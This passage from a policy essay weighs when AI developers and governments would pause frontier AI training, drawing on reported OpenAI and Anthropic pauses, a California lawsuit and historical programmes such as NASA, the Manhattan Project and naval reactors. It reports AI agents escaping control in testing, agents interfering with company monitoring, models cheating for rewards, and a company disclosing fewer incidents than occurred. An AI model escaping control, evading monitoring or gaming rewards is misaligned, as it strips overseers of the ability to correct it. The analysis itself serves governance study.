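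Something similar happened in the autumn. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second on Artificial Analysis's index by 18 November, within seven weeks of the halt ending. An optimist could conclude that companies have more room for caution than they think, because OpenAI stopped twice, cancelled a launch and stayed at the frontier. The same facts also suggest that the pauses did little to change when more capable models arrived.

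OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems. It was short of computing power in September, so it could have used some of the chips idled by the pause to serve paying customers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. If it did, the same pause would be more expensive in a year when chips were plentiful.

In both cases OpenAI itself decided when to end the pause. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This gives leaders who also have to raise money from investors great influence over how long a pause lasts. They can also change the framework, which OpenAI was already rewriting in August. Still, OpenAI paused without a government order or a law setting a level of capability at which it had to stop, and it accepted real delays that it could have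 avoided by saying less about its own test results.

The worked example gives a rough idea of why the pauses were short. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with the nearest rival three months behind, and shows how much a pause must reduce the 20% risk of catastrophe to justify the danger of being overtaken.

| Length of pause | Chance of being overtaken | Risk must fall below, for the company | Risk must fall below, for the public-minded decider |
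|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Two weeks | 8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| Six weeks | 23% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Three months | 50% | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |

A company can justify an 11-day halt even if it removes less than a fifth of the danger, and a reduction of that size seems possible when the halt is used to close a specific security gap. A six-week halt would have to remove almost all of the danger. A company can rarely count on open-ended alignment research to do that, so a company that reasons this way will stop to make repairs and then start again. The public-minded decider would also need a large reduction in danger to justify six weeks, but not as large as the company would.

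By this reckoning, Anthropic's six-week delay looks surprisingly long, probably because it stops only part of the company's work. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning while it delays training the next one, so a rival gains less than six weeks on it. Anthropic also had the top-ranked public model in November, which made a delay less risky for it than for a company trying to catch up. Even so, this is the clearest case of a company delaying training before anything had gone wrong. The test will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are ready.

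Unlike a pause after an accident, the 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. At today's pace, Anthropic loses little by waiting two weeks. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, Anthropic will give up far more progress by waiting, and will have a stronger reason to shorten the wait just when it is most useful.

### Competition to look safe

A reputation for safety can bring in customers and recruits, so AI companies compete over it. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic answered that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The frontier companies have signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, though Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on superintelligence hours after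 Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a speed limit.

Some of this competition is useful, because when one company publishes an account of its safeguards, journalists can ask the others why they haven't. But outsiders can't see most of what happens in training, so a company can also protect its reputation by keeping quiet. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is true, OpenAI's reputation gave it a reason both to be careful and to hide its failures.

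A reputation for safety also attracts criticism. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so not everyone who signed can have wanted Anthropic to slow down. The episode shows the drawback of making promises in a competitive market, since critics can fault a company for withdrawing a pledge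 but can't make the same charge against a rival that never made one.

### Can the courts make carelessness expensive?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident and others. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it had added and the reports it had published since July.

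The fines might be tiny. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue in November. A court could reach a far larger total by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, but OpenAI may say it made none, since it lost $10.9 billion in a quarter. OpenAI probably has more to fear from a binding order to change how it tests its models, because it couldn't pay a fine and continue as before.

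The effect on caution depends on what the court punishes. Bonta objects to OpenAI removing safeguards from models during experiments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the July tests used reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the models' hacking skills. A developer that never reduces safeguards for testing may not find out how dangerous its model is. A ruling against removing safeguards could therefore discourage useful safety tests, whereas a ruling against weak isolation would make developers run the same tests in safer conditions.

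Bonta's complaint may also lead other companies to disclose less, because it cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company could interfere with its monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. But he also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, so silence carries a legal risk too. Companies will learn whether disclosure or silence is riskier from how the court treats each.

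Liability is least useful for preventing the worst accidents. Because a company can't pay more than it has, liability gives it no more reason to avoid a disaster costing a hundred times its value than one that would just bankrupt it. If the company lost control of a superintelligence, there might not be a functioning court to hear a lawsuit. Lawsuits over smaller incidents can still help, because they make a company develop safety habits and build isolated test environments that it would also need when the risk of catastrophe is high.

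### Staff and charters

Employees know more about unreleased models than courts or customers do, and many are worried. In November Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what release would involve feared executives would choose profits over safety.

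These accounts are anonymous, and the most worried employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. But staff who own shares usually stand to lose money from a delay, which makes their warnings more credible than a competitor's. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", citing delays to the pretraining of a recent model.

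Some insiders would like the companies to keep frontier models to themselves and let outsiders benefit only through more limited products. This would reduce the commercial pressure to release each model but not the pressure to train the next one. Outside users could also no longer find faults that the company missed.

Staff can pressure executives because few people know how to build frontier models. Siddiqui reports that several OpenAI employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings before Altman told employees in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI had also just disclosed more about its agents' escapes, so it's unclear how much the resignations contributed to his statement. A drawback of resignations is that the cautious people leave, and those who remain are on average less likely to object next time. A threat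 by many employees to leave together would be more effective, but it's hard to organise when each knows only part of the evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal structures that leave room for caution. Each is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. When OpenAI took this form in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. Directors who vote for an expensive pause therefore have a good defence if shareholders complain.

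The charters do much less to force directors to be careful. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the charter against OpenAI. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it dropped its pause commitments, and it could defend that decision, too, as good for the public. A charter helps directors who already want to slow down, but directors still decide whether slowing down is wise.

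### Could rivals agree to slow down together?

If only competition keeps each company from waiting, a common rule might benefit them all. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed one on 30 November. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and say that OpenAI's own halt hurt its competitive position. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't set the threshold or explain how to pass.

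A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and a developer whose next model was likely to fall below it would first have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

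Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could make its model look weaker than it was by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models. Models also learn to cheat for rewards at this stage of training, so a badly chosen limit could make them more dangerous.

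OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, which would answer part of this objection. Both companies also have commercial interests in the answer. A cap on capability would restrict the leading company first, and in November Anthropic's best public model ranked just above OpenAI's. These interests don't make either argument wrong, and Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's figures suggests that the two companies might agree on some measure.

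Companies that agreed to a limit would still need a way to enforce it. A company that secretly passed the limit would gain most when everyone else respected it. Competitors that agree among themselves to hold back their products can also violate antitrust law. OpenAI has asked governments for measures that change companies' incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier. An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, so a joint pause would carry the same risk of being overtaken as one that the US government ordered.

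## Are public operators more careful than private ones?

A government that built frontier AI would have no investors to reassure and few customers to lose, so it might find it easier to wait than OpenAI or Anthropic does. No government is publicly known to have done this, but governments have long run hospitals, power plants, waterworks and spacecraft. Their record gives some idea of whether public ownership makes an operator more careful.

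### Blame and caution

The usual argument for official caution comes from drug approval. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, their families, journalists and legislators know whom to blame. If the regulator takes an extra two years to approve a good drug, some patients die who would have lived, but hardly anyone can tell which ones. Officials seldom win recognition for approving a useful drug early, but Frances Kelsey, the American official who held up thalidomide in the early 1960s, received an award from President Kennedy after doctors linked the drug to birth defects.

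Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it saves a net 850 lives on average. An official who takes full blame for the deaths but gets credit for only 5% of the lives saved would weigh 45 expected lives saved against 50 expected deaths, and would reject it.

Slow approval may improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American nuclear licensing, finds that reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many statistical controls. It also links greater participation by state governments to longer reviews. These correlations don't prove that longer reviews made the reactors safer.

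Blame has a similar effect in the worked example. Suppose an official who has to approve the next training run would take the blame for a catastrophe (L = 100) but get little credit for anyone's success (W = 20 and R = 20). For the official, rushing is worth −4, delaying and keeping the lead is worth 8, and delaying and losing the lead is worth −16. The official breaks even at a 50% risk of being overtaken, compared with 20.8% for the public-minded decider. An official who expected no blame for a rival's catastrophe would wait no matter how likely the rival was to win, even though the rival's AI carries a 30% risk. Fear of blame makes officials careful about what they approve, which can leave the public less safe.

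For an official in charge of building the AI, success would be a personal achievement, so W returns to 100 and the break-even risk to 20.8%. If losing to a rival would also be a humiliation (R = −20), the break-even risk falls to 16.1%, just above the company's 15%. Delay is also more embarrassing for builders, because everyone can see when they miss a deadline.

### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do it. The choice matters because contracts can't specify everything. A prison contract can set the number of meals a day, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force.

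In their model, a manager puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Improving quality is worth β(i), net of the cost of providing it. The contract covers none of these. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, and a prime (′) in the table marks the extra amount from one more unit of effort.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
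|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

A private contractor can cut costs without the government's permission, so it ignores the damage to quality and cuts too much. To be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both cost cuts and improvements, so the damage to quality enters the negotiation. But the government could replace the manager and still carry out part of the idea, so the manager bargains only over the remaining fraction, λ, and gets half of that. Public managers therefore do less harm through cost-cutting, but they usually have less reason to make improvements.

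To see how this can go either way, suppose cutting costs saves 20√e, improving quality gains 20√i, and λ is one half. The table compares two services. Each unit of cost-cutting effort lowers quality by one unit in the first service and by only 0.2 units in the second.

| | Costs saved | Net change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Private, high damage | 200 | 0 |
| Public, high damage | 40 | +46 |
| Private, low damage | 200 | +80 |
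| Public, low damage | 48 | +49 |

The private contractor is cheaper in both cases, but its quality is worse in one and better in the other. Hart and colleagues think prisons are close to the high-damage case. Tennessee's government found that one private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators gave this difference little weight because the prisons may have counted injuries differently. The operator of a private detention centre in New Jersey had won its contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. When a riot broke out there in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

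In the model, private companies are the better choice for rubbish collection, where cost-cutting does little damage, and for weapons, where innovation matters a great deal and a contract can specify performance. The better choice is unclear for schools, where cost-cutting can do serious harm but new ideas are valuable. Frontier AI is like schools in both respects. A company could pass every safety test in its contract while saving money on alignment research that no test measures. It might also have stronger reasons than a government laboratory to invent better alignment methods, if somebody would pay for them.

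Hart and colleagues suspect that competition protects quality in schools, because parents can judge quality and move their children. AI customers can judge whether a model writes good software, but not whether its successor would remain under control as a superintelligence, so competition rewards only part of the quality that matters. Hart and colleagues' model fits a company working under a government contract better than one selling to the public, though one can also treat regulation as a kind of incomplete contract.

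### When one government agency regulates another

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) argues that public agencies find safety rules more expensive to follow than companies do and have less to fear from breaking them. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to pay for it. The people a regulator is trying to protect end up paying any fine on a public agency, and the regulator can rarely close the agency down.

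Agencies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative and court battles but eventually won an exemption through legislation.

To test the theory, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities under two American laws. Their Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public) from 2000 to 2011. Their Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 water utilities (89% public), each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for the year, the state, earlier violations, some features of each facility, and local conditions such as income and unemployment.

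| | Public facilities compared with private ones | Approximate size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals out of compliance | 9% likelier | 1 percentage point |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% likelier | 1 percentage point |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 a year per utility |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 a year per utility |
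| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | 20% less likely | 5 percentage points |

A monitoring violation usually means that staff failed to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better guide to management than health violations, which a polluted river can cause. Monitoring is also the closest of these duties to what an AI regulator would ask of a developer, so the 29% gap is a bad sign for a government that expects its own AI project to report failures.

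The other gaps are smaller than the percentages make them look. About 11% of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year. Public ownership added roughly one percentage point, while being a major source of air pollution added about four. When the researchers included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference in compliance between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. Public violators were also slightly less likely to face sanctions other than fines, but only the difference in fines was statistically significant. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which he said can bring its own problems, such as a loss of accountability.

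### Nuclear plants and the profit motive

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the buyers would neglect it to increase their profits.

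Hausman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that weren't. This removes trends that affected the whole industry, such as better equipment, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. She looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. All of them fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

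Her explanation is that an accident can close a plant and stop its revenue. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is idle. The old utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so they may have cared less about a shutdown. Other researchers found that the sold plants also produced more electricity, as one would expect if better maintenance kept them running.

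The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in research on emergency shutdowns. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and it wasn't statistically significant in data from before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Neither analysis shows much sign that the sales made the plants more dangerous.

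*Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) shows that the sellers were regulated utilities that investors already owned, so Hausman was mainly comparing two kinds of private company rather than government with business. A state can also change managers' incentives without selling anything. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites research on Indian states that handed their coal plants to autonomous companies the states still owned, after which forced outages fell by 25%. Outages are reliability failures and need not endanger anyone, but the result suggests that managers' incentives can matter more than ownership.

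Hausman's mechanism also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The Hugging Face break-in didn't interrupt ChatGPT's sales, so OpenAI didn't lose revenue as the owner of a closed plant would. If a regulator suspended its sales for a week, OpenAI would lose about $960 million at November's rate of revenue. Like a reputation for safety, the threat of suspension would also give the company a reason to hide incidents. An agent's escape within the company's own network might be easier to hide than a reactor's emergency shutdown.

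### NASA's two lost shuttles

NASA both ran the space shuttle and decided when it was safe to launch, so the shuttle programme is a closer parallel to a government AI project than a city waterworks is.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its resources. Congress and the White House had encouraged the agency to keep a reliable schedule and offer competitive prices.

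Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its managers then reversed that advice, though its engineers continued to object. The Rogers Commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing objections. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference NASA and Thiokol held the day before the launch.

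After the loss of the shuttle Challenger, NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months, far longer than any AI company has paused so far. The recovery cost $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. A public agency can evidently survive a long and expensive halt, but NASA accepted this one only after a highly public disaster.

The caution didn't last. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people, after a piece of foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade and had outsourced some of its safety oversight. Managers were also trying to meet what the board considered an artificial deadline for delivering Node 2, a part of the International Space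 Station.

Senior managers may not have noticed that the deadline was putting pressure on workers. Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the investigation, said that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. Cowing (2003) adds in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* that NASA's leaders had constantly mentioned the planned date for Node 2.

NASA's run of successful flights had made the shuttle's risk hard to see. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger was lost. Even with a 2% risk of disaster on each flight, NASA would have had a 62% chance of completing those 24 without one. The agency completed another 87 missions before Columbia's last flight, and in September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. An AI project could make the same mistake after a series of training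 runs without a catastrophe, especially since each run produces a more capable system than the last.

These accidents show that the prospect of very public blame is not enough to make a builder cautious, since the officials who launched Challenger knew that the country would be watching. They don't show that a private operator would have been safer. Thiokol's managers gave way too, and there was no privately run shuttle for comparison.

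### How much of this applies to AI?

The studies of power plants, hospitals and waterworks count violations and malfunctions, which happen often enough to compare. They can't show whether public or private operators are better at preventing a disaster that has never happened. Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of catastrophe. That is plausible for a reactor, where a small failure can lead to a larger one, but less certain for AI, because a misaligned model might behave well in every test until it was capable enough to resist correction.

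All of these facilities also worked under established regulators with known standards, inspectors and penalties. A private AI developer in the United States faces no regulatory system as settled. A government developer could be harder still to supervise. If the Department of Energy ran a frontier project, the obvious inspectors would be at CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and both departments answer to the president. By Konisky and Teodoro's reasoning, the inspectors would hesitate to punish a fellow agency, and the project would appeal any punishment to officials above them. Secrecy would make inspection harder, and a military purpose could make any delay look like a threat to the country.

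Public ownership would remove the pressure from shareholders, which is an advantage. But officials running their own project would still face deadlines and competition from a rival, much as NASA did in the 1960s. Little in this evidence suggests that public ownership alone would make them careful.

A government running its own AI project could try to keep the caution of an approver by giving a separate safety office the power to stop a training run. The Rogers Commission similarly recommended in 1986 that NASA set up an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 17 years later that NASA had created the office without that direct authority, and that safety staff at each space flight centre still reported to that centre's director. An AI safety office would need its own budget and a head whom the project's director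 could not dismiss, and the government would have to grant both before the project had a deadline.

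## Does military urgency override official caution?

If the US government took over frontier AI, the armed forces would probably have a large say in the project, so military programmes may be a better guide to its conduct than hospitals or waterworks. A weapons programme may face a tighter deadline than NASA's managers did, and it can hide an accident for decades, whereas the whole country could see NASA's failures.

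### Why a security programme is different

Military planners have to prepare for the worst a rival might do. They tend to assume the rival is close behind, and they view its victory much as the fearful state in the worked example does. Secrecy makes mistaken estimates of the rival hard to correct because few outsiders can see the evidence. It also protects officials from the public blame that makes drug regulators cautious.

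An engineer in a military programme usually has to raise an objection with an officer who could miss a deadline because of it. The officer's superiors judge the programme by readiness, meaning how many working weapons it can field by a given date. A month of extra testing reduces readiness immediately, but nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

In war, waiting also does harm even when no rival is about to catch up. Suppose a delay harms the fearful state by an amount D, perhaps in soldiers' lives, on the same scale as before. Its break-even overtaking risk then falls from 11.1% to (20 − D)/180. If D is 10, the state will wait only if the risk of being overtaken is no higher than 5.6%. If D is 20, it gains nothing by waiting, even with no rival.

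Armed forces have their own reasons to be careful. Commanders don't want weapons that break down, kill friendly troops or act without orders. They can also enforce safety rules more strictly than most companies.

### The Manhattan Project and the atmosphere

The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered theoretical physicists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

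Hans Bethe calculated that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer still took the possibility seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Compton recalled years later that the project would have given up the bomb if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had worked out such a probability, so it's doubtful that the project ever had a formal limit.

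Fusion would spread through the air only if it produced heat faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, so the physicists compared the two rates. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react. The physicists assumed that the nuclei react very easily, and the heat lost still exceeded the heat produced. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

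Before the Trinity test, only people on the Manhattan Project checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, President Truman and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could each have called off the test, but they all wanted the bomb. Congress knew too little to step in. On the eve of the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi annoyed Groves by offering to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The test took place on 16 July 1945, in time for Truman to have the result at the Potsdam conference, which opened the next day. The army did not warn people living downwind about the fallout.

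The physicists were more cautious than one might expect in a secret wartime programme. They thought of the catastrophe three years in advance, worked on it and got the right answer. But they could have been wrong, as American weapon designers were in 1954 when they predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died. A team deciding whether to train a superintelligence would have less to base its decision on than either group had, because there is no equation for how such a system would behave.

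### Why the work went on after Germany dropped out

In 1942 Germany gave up trying to build a bomb in time for the war, but the Allies didn't know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Germany surrendered the following May, and work at Los Alamos sped up.

Japan was still fighting, and the United States planned to invade in November 1945. A delay would therefore have done serious harm even without a rival. Officials also had less noble reasons to carry on. The project had cost nearly $2 billion, and James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring harsh investigations. Some expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union.

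Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. He later wrote that at a dinner in March of that year he had heard Groves say the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In a 1985 essay he recalled that many of them stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in Japan, and a few because they feared for their careers.

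His departure had no visible effect on the project. By contrast, OpenAI employees who resigned in 2026 could at least warn the public. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused public terms of surrender. The petition went through Groves's office and didn't reach the president before the bombing of Hiroshima.

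The decision to continue shows that a project can go on after the fear that started it has gone. It doesn't show that the physicists would have accepted a large risk of catastrophe, because they already thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere was negligible. Bostrom notes that some people now want a "Manhattan Project for AI". A government might promise to slow such a project down once it was safely ahead, but by then the project might have acquired new purposes, and its managers would have a large budget to justify.

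### Accidents that governments could hide

The Soviet Union rushed to build its Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals to catch up with the American bomb. From 1949 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which supplied villages with drinking water. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling system failed. Radioactive material spread over roughly 20,000 square kilometres, where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved about 10,000 of them, many after months of delay and without telling them why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in the West in 1976, but the Soviet government didn't admit it until 1989.

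In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest account would have revealed the violation. Doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had happened. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

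The American programme also kept a radioactive release secret. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine, apparently to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plants from the air. Residents did not find out until 1986.

In each case secrecy did harm after the release as well as before it. People downwind couldn't protect themselves, and engineers at other plants couldn't learn from the mistake. A secret AI project could cause similar harm by hiding an agent's escape from other developers whose systems had the same weakness.

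### The US Navy's reactors

The American navy faced the same rival with the same kind of technology and was far more careful. Since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, the navy has accumulated thousands of reactor-years without a reactor accident that harmed its crews or the public. Soviet submarines had several fatal reactor accidents, including a coolant leak on K-19 in 1961 that killed eight men within weeks and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 in 1985 that killed ten.

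Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American programme for more than three decades. He held posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, so the admirals who wanted more submarines could not simply overrule him. When the navy tried to retire him in 1953, Congress pressed it to promote him instead. His office controlled reactors from design to disposal, and he personally interviewed the officers who would run them. Since 1982 the director has served an eight-year term, long enough to outlast most officials who might push for a shortcut.

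The programme was secret, but people outside the navy could examine it. When the commission's safety advisers worried about a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, its builders enclosed it in a huge steel sphere that could contain a leak. The navy also had much to lose from an accident, because crews slept a few metres from the reactor and ports could have refused to admit nuclear ships.

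Rickover's standards didn't extend to the whole submarine. USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe burst and the reactor shut down. The navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documents proving that every part needed to keep water out, or to bring the submarine back to the surface, meets its standard. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has since lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later cited both SUBSAFE and Rickover's reactor programme as examples for NASA.

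### What separates the careful programmes from the careless ones

| Programme | Who an accident would hurt | Who outside the programme could step in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Everyone if the air ignited, otherwise mostly people downwind | Hardly anyone below the president | A correct check on ignition, but no warning of fallout |
| Mayak | Workers and villagers | Nobody with any independence | A major accident, hidden for 32 years |
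| Sverdlovsk laboratory | Staff and people downwind | Nobody with any independence | At least 66 deaths and a false explanation |
| US naval reactors | Crews, and the navy's access to ports | A civilian agency and Congress | No serious reactor accident |

All four programmes were secret and faced a feared rival, so neither condition makes carelessness inevitable. In the naval programme, unlike the others, an accident would have damaged the mission itself, and the safety chief was independent enough to refuse a deadline. At Mayak, villagers bore much of the harm, and the plant could keep making plutonium. The Manhattan Project also fits this pattern, since its leaders were careful about the one accident that would have killed them too but much more casual about fallout on ranchers.

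This gives some hope that a military would be careful with superintelligence, but only if the general in charge believes it is dangerous. Submariners could learn from small leaks and faults, and nobody doubted that radiation could kill a crew. A misaligned AI, however, might look like an excellent weapon until it was too late to correct it.

### When states have held back

Governments have sometimes stopped testing a weapon. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests when negotiations opened on 31 October. After two more Soviet tests in early November, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing for almost three years, without a treaty or inspectors. The public was alarmed about fallout, and Eisenhower's advisers thought that the United States was ahead and could safely stop.

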